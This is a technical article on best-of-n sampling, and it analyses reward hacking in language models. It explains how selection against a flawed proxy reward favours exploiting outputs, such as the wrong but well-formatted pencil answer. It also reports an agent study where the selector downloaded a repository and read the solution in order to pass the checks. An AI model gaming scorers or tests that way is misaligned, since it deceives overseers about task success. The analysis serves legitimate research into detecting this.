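# Measuring how anomalous best-of-n selected outputs are under the base model

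## Best-of-n sampling and what counts as an anomalous output

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The user draws n responses to the same prompt, scores each with an automatic rule, and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats the method as a random search for a high-scoring output and notes that it works with almost any model. It also warns that the scoring rule may have flaws, and that a larger n makes it easier to find outputs that exploit them. Are the selected outputs unusual for the model that generated them, and would anyone notice?

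The base model, or reference policy, is the model that generates the n responses. It can be a model with only pretraining, but many experiments use an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further to follow requests. Which outputs count as anomalous depends on this choice.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it picks a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

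p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Settings such as temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities at each step, change the result, so the relevant p is the one the sampler used.

Since the product of several hundred token probabilities is tiny, it is easier to work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A response's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. If a model averages half a nat per token, a 300-token response has a surprisal of 150 nats and a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Such a low probability is normal, because nearly any other 300-token response from the same model would have a similarly small one.

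An output's probability is low only relative to something, and the natural comparison is the surprisal that the model's own outputs usually have. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, and it lands heads with probability 0.9. The single most probable sequence is all heads, with a surprisal of about 105 nats, but in practice it never occurs. The flips nearly always produce a sequence with roughly 100 tails. Each such sequence has a surprisal of around 325 nats, so it is far less probable than all heads, but there are so many of them that together they carry nearly all the probability. They form the typical set, the outputs whose surprisal is close to the average. An output can fall outside this set by being either too probable or too improbable.

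### One prompt, four answers

Take the prompt "Pencils cost $2 for three. How much do 12 pencils cost?" The right answer is $8. Suppose the base model produces the four responses below. The scores and surprisals are invented.

| Response | Score | Correct? | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Twelve pencils make four groups of three, so 4 × $2 = $8." | 1.9 | yes | 15 |
| B. "$8" | 0.6 | yes | 2 |
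| C. Restates the problem, works through three steps with headings, swaps the 2 and the 3 along the way, and concludes "$18" | 2.4 | no | 70 |
| D. "12 × $2 = $24." | −0.3 | no | 9 |

Best-of-4 returns C. In the notation of Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, the procedure draws y₁, …, yₙ independently from the base model and returns the y_k with the largest r(x, y_k), where r is the score. Nothing in it edits a response or writes a new one. Other search methods alter text directly to raise its score and can end up with strings that no sampler would produce, but a best-of-n winner is always something the base model wrote unaided. Selection changes only how often each response comes out on top. (KL divergence, the usual summary of that change, grows at most about as fast as the logarithm of n.)

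The score in the table is a proxy reward. It might come from a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences), a verifier or a set of tests. The score is meant to track true quality, which here means whether the answer is $8. In most experiments, researchers have to replace true quality with something they can check, such as exact answers, stricter tests, human judgment or a stronger reward model.

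Response C is an exploiting output because its proxy reward is high and its true quality is low. The example is invented but plausible. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) points out that reward models are known to favor certain formatting and surface patterns that need not go with correct reasoning. The definition requires a high proxy reward because low quality alone doesn't show that the scorer was exploited. If all four responses had been wrong, the winner would have been wrong under any scoring rule, and its error would reflect the difficulty of the problem more than a fault in the scorer. A sensible test of "high" is the score's base percentile, which is the share of base-model outputs to the same prompt that score lower.

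Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the way selection favors such outputs to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the winning estimate is usually too high because it is the highest. In best-of-n, candidates whose scores are too high by chance have the same advantage, and a larger n gives more chances for a large error.

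*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments on robot-control models that illustrate the downside of always choosing the top-scoring candidate. With one kind of error in the predicted motion, choosing the top scorer among 75 candidates led to safe completion in 48.7% of runs. Drawing at random from the 75, with the odds weighted toward high scores, raised this to 53.0%. So the top scorer was often a worse choice than a candidate slightly below it, though the gain is modest and 53.0% comes from the best of the four weightings tried.

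An exploiting output is a single response that can occur at any n, whereas overoptimization is a fall in average true quality as selection grows stronger. Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking by such a fall, which begins past some threshold while the average proxy reward keeps rising. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. At values of n below the peak, many selected responses may still be exploits, but gains on other problems outweigh them.

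### Two expectations about the winners

The argument for expecting the highest-scoring outputs to be bizarre is called edge instantiation. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an entry in an online reference work, argues that for most goals people might formalize or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at a "weird extreme" of the possible solutions. For example, an agent told to maximize smiles covers the universe in molecular smiley faces, because smaller faces allow more of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described the general mechanism in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), writing that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often set the rest to extreme values.

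The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that a single sample from a model trained on human text should resemble something a person would do, but that taking the best of many samples weakens that resemblance. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes by analogy that almost none of the faces from an image generator are blatantly misshapen. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, first published by their company Mechanize, call the misbehavior that critics cite in current AI systems "distinctly human, not alien".

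### Improbable, rare or strange

People who disagree about whether a selected output is anomalous may be using the word in different senses. It has at least three, and an output can easily be anomalous in one sense but not another.

An output can be an improbable string, meaning the base model would almost never produce those exact tokens. As the arithmetic above showed, this is true of nearly every long response, so by itself it indicates little more than length.

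An output can be anomalous because it belongs to a class of responses that the base model rarely produces, such as responses that share its length, number of headings, language, or high score. Anyone can estimate how common a class is by drawing a few thousand responses to the prompt and counting those that belong to it. But every response belongs to some rare class if the description is narrow enough ("answers about pencils that use the word *gross* twice"), so whoever measures this has to choose the class before looking at the selected output, or at least not tailor it to that output.

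Finally, an output can be strange to a reader, which depends on both the response and the reader. A specialist and a hurried customer will disagree about what is strange, and neither can see the model's probabilities.

In the pencil example, suppose 30% of the base model's responses to the prompt have the restatement, steps and headings of response C. The exact string C is improbable, at about 4 × 10⁻³¹, but it belongs to a common class, and a reader who doesn't check the arithmetic will find nothing strange in it. Suppose also that the model replies "I can't help with that" once in 400 draws. This refusal has a surprisal of only 6 nats, so as an exact string it is more probable than C by a factor of more than 10²⁷. But refusals are a rare class for this prompt, and a reader would find a refusal to price pencils strange.

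If a model solves a contest problem once in a thousand attempts, a correct solution is rare for that model but may look normal to a reader. Conversely, a raw pretrained model may answer a question and then invent more exercises and answer those too. A reader would find this odd, but it may be routine for that model.

Yu and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to "atypical" responses, a rare class that, strictly, means responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. They use samples from the base model as a practical stand-in for that data, but a response can be typical of one but not the other. Arbital's "weird extreme" is about how a solution looks to people, so evidence for either claim does not settle the other.

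A batch of outputs can be anomalous under the base model even when no single output in it is. Beirami and colleagues use a toy model with two possible outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability one half, and a score that prefers 1. Under best-of-10, the chance of getting a 0 is 1 in 1,024. A single 1 is almost no evidence of selection, since half of all unselected outputs are also 1. But someone who sees twenty 1s in a row can be nearly certain that selection took place, because the base model would produce them about once in a million tries, while best-of-10 does so 98% of the time.

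### The comparison that the evidence needs

Best-of-n selected outputs have unusually high scores, whether or not they exploit the scoring rule. If the rule produces no ties, the chance that at least one of n draws lands in the top 1% of base-model scores is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for n = 100 and over 99% for n = 512. Anything that tends to accompany a high score, such as length, will also be unusual in the selected outputs, including those that are entirely correct. So if exploiting outputs are longer, more heavily formatted and farther from the average response than ordinary base-model samples, selection for high scores could explain the differences.

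The evidence therefore needs to cover three groups of outputs: ordinary base outputs, selected outputs of high true quality, and selected outputs that exploit the proxy. If ordinary outputs average 250 tokens and exploiting ones average 400, length helps distinguish the exploiting outputs from the high-quality selected ones when the latter average 260 tokens, but not when they also average 400, because the extra length is then common to both selected groups.

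Published comparisons often have only two of these groups because they set out to answer a different question. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) is a careful example. It concerns agents that carry out computer tasks over many turns, with a second model selecting the best of several proposed actions at each turn. The experimenters examined all 2,300 attempts that passed the tasks' automatic checks, looking for shortcuts such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. Shortcuts were rare with and without selection, and no best-of-n setting differed significantly from its baseline. In one of the 1,870 passing attempts under best-of-n, the selector repeatedly chose actions that downloaded a repository and read the solution in it. These results show how often selection leads to cheating, but not whether the cheating attempts would look odd beside honest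 successes, which would be hard to measure with so few cheating attempts.

All three groups should also come from the same prompts. Wrong winners are more common on hard problems, which tend to produce longer and more convoluted responses in every group, so a researcher who compares responses across different prompts can mistake the effects of difficulty for signs of exploitation. Matching prompts takes extra sampling because each run of best-of-n yields only one winner. A researcher can draw 4,000 responses to a prompt, split them into 40 batches of 100, and keep the winner of each batch. Some prompts will yield both correct winners and high-scoring wrong ones, which allows a fair comparison. This method excludes prompts on which every winner is an exploit, though the scoring rule may perform worst on those prompts.

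It also helps to split the ordinary outputs by true quality. Unlike good winners, exploiting outputs are wrong, and wrong answers may look different from correct ones even without selection. A researcher can compare an exploiting output with ordinary wrong answers to the same prompt to check whether it is unusual or just a typical mistake with a good score.

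## How far best-of-n moves the output distribution

We can calculate how far best-of-n moves a model's output distribution in a few steps, because the procedure uses only the rank of each response's score. We don't need to list how often the model writes each output and how often best-of-n returns it. Such a list is feasible for a toy model, but a real model has far too many possible outputs.

### The winner's rank

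Let u be a response's base percentile, written as a fraction (0.9 for the 90th percentile). Suppose for now that scores never tie and that no single response has a noticeable probability. Then u is uniform on [0, 1] for a single output sampled from the base model, whatever the distribution of scores, so 10% of such outputs have u above 0.9 and 1% have u above 0.99.

The winner of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do. The draws are independent, so this has probability uⁿ, and the derivative gives the density of the winner's rank:

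density at u = n·uⁿ⁻¹

Ordinary outputs have density 1 at every rank, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the factor by which selection multiplies a response's probability. This factor can never exceed n. At n = 16, it is close to 16 for the top-ranked responses, 1 for a response at the 83rd percentile, and 1/2,048 for the median response.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over selected outputs. At rank u the logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u over winners takes one integration by parts:

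∫₀¹ log u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = [uⁿ log u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ uⁿ⁻¹ du = −1/n

Substituting this gives the standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Someone who knows both the scorer and n can test a batch of outputs for selection by computing the factor by which best-of-n changes each output's probability. Multiplying these factors together gives the odds in favor of selection. The KL divergence is the average amount that each selected output adds to the natural logarithm of those odds. Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to 6.9 nats, so the number of outputs needed to reach them is roughly 6.9 divided by the KL divergence.

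| n | KL (nats) | Selected outputs needed, on average, for 1,000-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 36 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 4 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2 |

Once n is large, each doubling adds only about 0.69 nats. (Selecting block by block while a response is being written can move the distribution much farther, since each block can add its own contribution.)

Best-of-n also changes the distribution about as little as possible for the improvement in score it achieves. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) derived the distribution whose responses most often outscore the base model's at a given KL divergence. This optimal distribution multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(cu), for some constant c, whereas best-of-n uses a factor proportional to uⁿ⁻¹. At the same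 KL divergence, their win rates differ most at n = 2, by less than one percentage point.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Many papers have treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues cite six that did, and then disprove the equality with the two-output model described earlier. There best-of-n returns the lower-scoring output, 0, with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence is

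KL = log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ)

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Entropy is never negative, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. At n = 10 the true value is 0.685 nats and the formula gives 1.40. At n = 1,000 the true value is still 0.69 and the formula gives 5.91.

The formula is wrong here because output 1 occupies all the ranks from 0.5 to 1. The continuous calculation gives rank 0.99 a much larger factor than rank 0.51, but in this model both ranks belong to the same output, which can have only one factor. In general, an output that occupies the ranks from a to b wins with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, so its factor is (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a), the average of n·uⁿ⁻¹ over those ranks. Replacing varying factors with their average never raises the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound for every model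 and prompt, and also for the average over any set of prompts. Published plots of reward against KL therefore make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is if their KL values came from the formula.

Ties in the score have the same effect as probable outputs, and they are common when the scorer is a set of tests that a program either passes or fails. Suppose 20% of the base model's programs pass. If at least one of the n candidates passes, best-of-n returns a passing program, and the relative probabilities of the passing programs are the same as under the base model. Best-of-n changes only the share of programs that pass, which can rise from 20% to at most 100%, so the divergence can't exceed log 5, about 1.61 nats, even at n = 1,000.

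Beirami and colleagues derive the matching result for a procedure that keeps drawing until a response reaches a threshold score. If a single draw reaches the threshold with probability w, the divergence is exactly log(1/w). They also give an unbiased estimate of this divergence that doesn't require knowing w. If draw M is the first to reach the threshold, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if M = 1.

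### When the formula is accurate

The formula is accurate when the n candidates are very unlikely to include the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The error is therefore small whenever n²δ is far below 1. In the earlier 300-token example, where every response has a probability near 10⁻⁶⁶, the error is negligible at any practical n.

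Few models are that uniform, though, and a single stock reply can make δ large. Suppose a model gives the same one-line refusal once in 400 draws and otherwise writes long responses that never repeat. Then δ is 0.0025, and at n = 100 the bound on the error is about 50 nats, which is useless when the formula's value is only 3.62 nats. The proof also gives a finer bound, which replaces δ with the probability that two independent draws are identical. Here that probability is about (1/400)², and the bound falls to 0.12 nats. An occasional stock reply therefore causes little error, but the formula can be badly wrong for a prompt that usually gets the same short answer.

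The error also has a lower bound, which depends on the probability of the single highest-scoring response. Once n times that probability is well above 1, best-of-n returns this response nearly every time, and increasing n further barely changes the output distribution. The formula's value keeps rising with n, so the error grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of n times that probability.

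### Estimating the divergence when responses repeat

For prompts with short or repetitive answers, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the winner's probability under the base model, which they call ε. The idea is to treat the winner as if it were the highest-scoring response of all, so that it occupies the ranks from 1 − ε to 1, and to treat everything below it as continuous. The calculation goes as follows:

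1. Run best-of-n and compute ε for the winner by multiplying its token probabilities.
2. Compute the contribution of the ranks below 1 − ε, which is (1 − ε)ⁿ × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n].
3. Compute the contribution of the winner's own block, which is [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] × log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε).
4. Add the two, and average the sum over repeated runs.

When ε is tiny, the estimate reduces to the standard formula. When n·ε is large, it approaches log(1/ε), the winner's surprisal. In the two-output model, ε is one half whichever output wins, and at n = 10 the estimate is 0.687 nats, compared with a true value of 0.685.

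The estimate always lies between zero and the formula. The authors conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence, which would make it a safe bound. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of random numerical trials turned up no counterexample. They have proved the conjecture for a version of the estimate that uses the probability of the highest-scoring response overall, but a user who has seen only n candidates can't be sure which response that is.

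The first tests used models small enough for exact calculation. With 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 equally likely outputs, the true divergence levels off once n approaches the number of outputs, and the estimator followed it closely. In a harder case with five outputs, the highest-scoring one had probability 0.0001 and the other four shared the rest equally. With a few dozen draws, the best of the four common outputs nearly always wins, so the divergence settles near log 4, about 1.4 nats. It stays there until n approaches 10,000, when the rare output begins to turn up and the divergence climbs again. The estimator tracked this pattern well on average, but single estimates can be far off because a run either finds the rare output or doesn't, and ε differs by a factor of 2,500 between the two cases.

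The tests on a real model used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B on four prompts from the Alpaca dataset. The score was log-likelihood in one set of runs and brevity in another. On "What is the capital of France?" the standard formula was already much too high at n of about 20, while the estimator stayed close to the proven bound. The authors describe the prompts as cherry-picked, and both scores favor short or probable responses, where the formula does worst. These results are therefore weak evidence of how often the correction matters in practice. It probably almost never matters when a reward model picks among essays.

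### Working from samples alone

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the selection worked. KL divergence is much harder to estimate from only two samples of text, one from the base model and one from the selected distribution. The estimate requires the ratio of two probabilities for each selected output. Counting can't supply these probabilities because long responses don't repeat, so each appears in only one sample. Access to the base model gives the denominator. The numerator is the probability that selection returns that exact text, which depends on the response's rank under a scorer that the observer may not have. Gui and colleagues call this "a very high dimensional estimation problem" and warn that measured KL often fails to reflect changes a reader would notice.

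With the scorer available, it's enough to estimate the winner's rank, which is a one-dimensional task. This still takes many draws when n is large. At n = 1,000, a typical winner is at about the 99.9th percentile, so around ten of 10,000 fresh base outputs will outscore it. A chance variation of three in that count shifts the estimated log-factor by 0.3 nats.

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, give two sample-based bounds on the divergence of soft best-of-n. Soft best-of-n picks one of n candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is the candidate's score and a larger β favors high scores more strongly. It approaches ordinary best-of-n as β grows. The upper bound is log n minus the entropy of the candidates' shares of the total weight, averaged over many pools of candidates. It is never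 below the procedure's true divergence, and it exceeds the divergence of the infinite-n version by at most log 2. An extensive numerical search suggests that the largest excess may be nearer 0.15 nats.

The lower bound comes from placing a returned response in many fresh pools of competitors and averaging its chance of selection. Multiplying that average by n estimates the factor by which selection raised the response's probability. In ordinary best-of-n, a response is selected if it beats n − 1 fresh draws, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, so the method recovers the rank formula.

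Neither bound helps much for plain best-of-n with long responses. When the top scorer takes all the weight, the entropy is zero and the upper bound is log n, nearly a full nat looser than the formula, which requires no sampling. The upper bound is more useful when scores tie. If 20 of 100 candidates share the top score, the pool contributes log 5, in line with the pass/fail calculation above. The lower bound also takes a lot of computation. To get reference values in one of their simulations, Phan and colleagues used 50,000 returned outputs with 2,000 fresh pools for each, or 100 million pools. That is easy with 1,000 possible outputs and a known distribution, but impractical when a language model has to generate a page of text for every candidate.

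### How well an observer can do with one output

KL divergence is an average over a batch, and it doesn't directly give the chance of recognizing a single selected output. The quantity for that is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one class of outputs. To find it for best-of-n, consider an observer who knows the scorer and n, and who has to decide whether a given response was a best-of-n winner or a plain base sample. The best rule is to answer "winner" whenever winners are more common than ordinary outputs at that rank, which means whenever n·uⁿ⁻¹ is above 1. Solving for u gives the threshold:

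u* = n^(−1/(n−1))

A winner ranks above u* with probability 1 − (u*)ⁿ, and an ordinary output does so with probability 1 − u*. The difference between these is u* − (u*)ⁿ, and since (u*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/n, it simplifies to

total variation = n^(−1/(n−1)) × (1 − 1/n)

The total variation distance between the best-of-n and base distributions is 0.25 at n = 2 and 0.78 at n = 16. At n = 16, an observer trying to tell selected outputs from ordinary ones does best by flagging those that score above the base model's 83rd percentile. This correctly identifies 95% of selected outputs and wrongly flags 17% of ordinary ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the observer is right 89% of the time, compared with 62.5% at n = 2.

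No other rule has a lower sum of error rates. By a classical inequality, which *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors* (2025) uses to analyze watermark detection, the two error rates of any rule sum to at least 1 minus the total variation distance. The errors of 5% and 17% sum to that minimum, apart from rounding.

An observer who doesn't know the scorer and sees only a response's likelihood, length or style can do no better than this, and will usually do much worse. These properties are computed from the response, so they can't contain more information about where it came from than the response itself does. Knowing the right answer to the prompt doesn't help either. A reader who knows that 12 pencils cost $8 can see that "$18" is wrong, but selection favors right and wrong responses equally when their scores are equal.

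Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, uses the same reasoning about ranks to derive bounds for a whole family of distance measures. Mroueh also shows that the KL formula is exact when the set of possible responses is infinite, each response has its own score, and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. Real language models meet these conditions only approximately, so the values in the table, which are exact in the ideal case, are upper bounds for real models.

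| n | KL, selected from base (nats) | KL, base from selected (nats) | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 0.78 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 122 | 63 | 0.955 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 | 499 | 0.992 |

The two KL columns differ so much because a winner can raise the odds that selection was used by at most a factor of n, whereas a single mediocre response can nearly rule selection out. At n = 16, a median-ranked response lowers those odds by a factor of about 2,000. The second column averages the evidence against selection from ordinary outputs, and it grows almost in proportion to n.

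Best-of-1,000 has a total variation of 0.992 because nearly all of its outputs score in the top 0.7% for their prompt, which is the purpose of the procedure. This doesn't show that the outputs are bizarre, since a response can score that well and otherwise look like any other.

### How far selection shifts length, style or quality

Selection also moves any property that tends to go along with a high score. Take some measurable feature of a response, such as its length, with a standard deviation of σ across base outputs to one prompt and a correlation of ρ with the score. Suppose the average value of the feature rises or falls in a straight line with the score. Then base outputs that score z standard deviations above the mean have, on average, a feature value ρσz above its own mean. Since best-of-n chooses by score alone, winners with that score have the same average feature value as ordinary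 outputs with that score. Averaging over winners gives

shift in the feature ≈ ρ × σ × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws)

provided the scores are roughly normal. The last factor is 0.56 at n = 2, 1.77 at n = 16 and 3.24 at n = 1,000.

Suppose responses average 250 tokens with a standard deviation of 80, and length has a correlation of 0.3 with the score. Best-of-16 winners then average about 292 tokens and best-of-1,000 winners about 328. The increase to 328 is large for an average, but a single 328-token response is less than one standard deviation above the base model's mean, so its length would not look unusual.

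The example also shows how much harder it is to detect selection without knowing the scorer. At n = 16, selection shifts length by about half a standard deviation. If lengths are normal and selection leaves their spread about the same, the best guess from length alone about whether a response was selected is right about 60% of the time, against 89% for someone who can compute the score. The length of each selected response adds about 0.14 nats of evidence on average, so an observer using only length needs around 50 selected responses to reach odds of 1,000 to 1, while an observer with the scorer needs four. Length can therefore reveal selection clearly across a large enough batch, even though it is nearly useless for judging a single response.

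KL divergence limits the size of such shifts. Mroueh shows that if a reward's tails under the base model are no heavier than a normal distribution's, its average can't rise by more than √(2σ²·KL), where σ is now the standard deviation of that normal distribution. The argument works for any feature with such tails. In units of σ, the limit is 1.92 at n = 16 and 3.44 at n = 1,000. The proxy reward, with a correlation of 1, comes close to these limits, rising by 1.77 and 3.24. True quality is subject to the same kind of limit, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also bounds the gain in true reward by the square root of the KL divergence. These limits apply to the size of a shift but not its direction, and a feature with a negative correlation falls as selection increases.

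The straight-line assumption is the shift formula's weak point, especially for exploits. The correlation describes the bulk of the base model's outputs, but best-of-n at large n selects from the extreme top, where the relation between score and feature may be quite different. Suppose one response in 1,000 uses a trick that fools the scorer, and these responses are exactly the top 0.1% by score. The correlation between the trick and the score is about 0.11, so the shift formula predicts that 1.2% of best-of-1,000 winners use the trick. The actual rate is 63%, because the winner uses the trick whenever any of the 1,000 candidates does.

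*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n can change a distribution's shape and concentration as well as its mean, and that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. A model that treats selection as only raising the mean of a normal distribution will not capture these effects.

Someone with a large sample of base outputs can avoid the assumption by ranking them by score and averaging the feature with weights n·uⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the number of outputs by 1 plus the chi-squared value in the table above gives approximately the number of equally weighted winners that would be as informative. For 4,000 base outputs, this is 484 at n = 16 but only 8 at n = 1,000. The estimate at n = 1,000 would be nearly worthless, especially for the rare features that most need checking.

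### The same divergence for a good scorer and a bad one

In the continuous case the KL divergence depends on n and nothing else. Gui and colleagues emphasize that it is the same constant for every prompt, and so is the chance that a winner outscores a fresh base sample, which is n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues explain this win rate by imagining n + 1 independent draws, n of them for best-of-n and one for the base model. Each draw is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins n times out of n + 1. (With ties or repeated responses, n/(n + 1) becomes an upper bound.)

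Neither calculation depends on the quality of the scorer. Suppose one scorer ranks essays perfectly by true quality and another has a flaw that puts worthless essays on top. At n = 1,000, selecting with either scorer produces a divergence of about 5.91 nats and a winner that outscores a fresh base sample 99.9% of the time. The divergence therefore can't be used to tell whether selection has found improvements or exploits.

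The divergence also doesn't measure how strange the outputs are. Suppose the score is a checksum, a number computed from the characters of the text and unrelated to its meaning, with enough possible values that ties are negligible. Best-of-1,000 still has a divergence of 5.91 nats and a total variation of 0.992, and an observer who knows the checksum rule can identify nearly every winner. But because the checksum isn't correlated with length, style or correctness, selection doesn't shift any of them, and the winners look to a reader like ordinary samples from the base model.

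In practice, too, models with equal KL divergence can produce very different outputs. Gui and colleagues trained versions of Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several preference-training methods and compared their outputs on dialogue and summarization. Some methods nearly doubled the average response length while achieving win rates similar to those of a model trained to imitate best-of-n, and the estimated KL divergence did not reflect this variation in length.

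## The base-model likelihood of a selected output

KL divergence describes a whole distribution of outputs. To find out whether one selected response is unusual, we can start with the probability that the base model gives to that exact text.

### Scoring one response

One pass of the base model over the prompt and response gives the log-probability of each response token, including the end-of-response token. The negative sum of these log-probabilities is the response's surprisal.

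Comparing that surprisal with those of perhaps 1,000 fresh responses to the same prompt, scored in the same way, shows whether it is unusual. The base percentile here is the share of these responses with a lower surprisal than the selected one. An unselected response is equally likely to land at any percentile. One in twenty lands above the 95th and one in twenty below the 5th, so a very low percentile is as unusual as a very high one.

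With 1,000 fresh responses, an estimate near the 95th percentile has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If none of the 1,000 has a higher surprisal than the selected response, the true share of such responses is probably below 0.3%, but the sample can't show how far below.

The n − 1 losing candidates are a poor substitute for fresh responses. If high scores tend to go with high surprisal, the losers tend to have lower surprisals than ordinary outputs, which makes the winner look more unusual than it is. The bias is worst at small n, since at n = 2 the only loser is the lower-scoring of two draws.

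Percentiles from different prompts can be pooled because each is relative to its own prompt. If selection is unrelated to surprisal, they spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 29. Over 400 prompts, the mean has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a mean percentile of 57 would be strong evidence that selection is related to surprisal, even though a single response at the 57th percentile is ordinary.

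### Length

Surprisal adds up over tokens, so longer responses usually have more of it. In the pencil example, the exploiting response C had a surprisal of 70 nats and the correct response A had 15. Suppose C is 140 tokens long and A is 20. Then C averages 0.5 nats per token and A averages 0.75, so C has the lower average despite its much higher total.

This matters for best-of-n because many scorers favor longer responses. In the earlier length example, best-of-1,000 winners were about 78 tokens longer than ordinary responses. At half a nat per token, the extra length adds about 39 nats of surprisal, even if the wording is just as predictable.

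Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes most of the effect of length. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) uses per-token averages for this reason when selecting answers by likelihood. But the average still depends somewhat on length, since it varies more among short responses, where one unexpected word can change it a lot. It is safer to compare the selected response with fresh samples of about the same length, and to report its percentile among them beside the unadjusted percentile.

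Another correction uses the entropy of each step, which is the average surprisal of the next token before the sampler draws it. It subtracts each step's entropy, available from the same pass of the model, from the surprisal of the token drawn, then sums the differences. For ordinary samples the total averages zero, because each step contributes zero on average. A total far above zero means that the response contains more improbable choices than the model's uncertainty would explain. This measure is nearly useless for detecting repetition, because once a response is stuck in a loop, the next token is almost certain and both its surprisal and the entropy are close to zero.

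### Matching the sampler's settings

Like temperature, truncation changes the probabilities that the sampler uses. Top-p sampling, a common form, keeps the most probable tokens at each step until their probabilities add up to at least p, then discards the rest and rescales what remains. With p = 0.9, rescaling multiplies the probability of a kept token by at most 1/0.9. Scoring a truncated sample with the untruncated model therefore overstates its surprisal by at most 0.105 nats per token, or 27 nats over 256 tokens. Scoring an untruncated sample with the truncated probabilities can produce an infinite error, because a long response drawn without truncation will probably contain some token that top-p sampling would have discarded, which gives the whole response a probability of zero.

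Percentiles are less sensitive than raw surprisals to how the scoring handles the sampler's settings. If the selected response and the fresh ones come from the same sampler, the percentile is a valid ranking even when the scoring ignores those settings, because both are scored the same way. Using different samplers for the candidates and the fresh responses makes the comparison invalid.

The biased coin from earlier shows how much temperature alone can lower surprisal. Its 1,000 flips had a typical surprisal of 325 nats, with a standard deviation of about 21. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them, which raises the probability of heads from 0.9 to 0.988. A sequence of 1,000 flips then contains about 12 tails, and its surprisal under the original coin is about 132 nats. Practically every such sequence would rank at the very bottom in surprisal when compared with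 sequences drawn at temperature 1, although no selection took place.

### Surprisals of 128 Mistral responses

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) reports what it calls KL divergences for 128 responses to one prompt, which asks for famous actors who started their careers on Broadway. The responses were random samples from the base model, an instruction-tuned version of the small open model Mistral 7B. The values ranged from 627 to 5,870, with a mean of 1,854 and a standard deviation of 1,039.

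The name comes from the way the authors define a penalty for straying from the base model. For each candidate y they consider a policy π_y that always returns y. KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, and here there is only one output to average over:

KL(π_y ‖ p) = 1 × log(1 / p(y | x)) = −log p(y | x)

This is the surprisal of y. The term is correct for a system that gives the same answer to the prompt every time, but each best-of-n run draws new candidates and usually returns a different winner. The KL divergence of best-of-128 from the base model is at most 3.86 nats, less than a hundredth of the lowest surprisal among the 128 candidates.

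Since the 128 responses were a random sample, their whole range is ordinary variation. The highest value is nearly four standard deviations above the mean, while the lowest is only 1.2 below it. Because the distribution is so skewed, a percentile is a better guide to how unusual a value is than a count of standard deviations.

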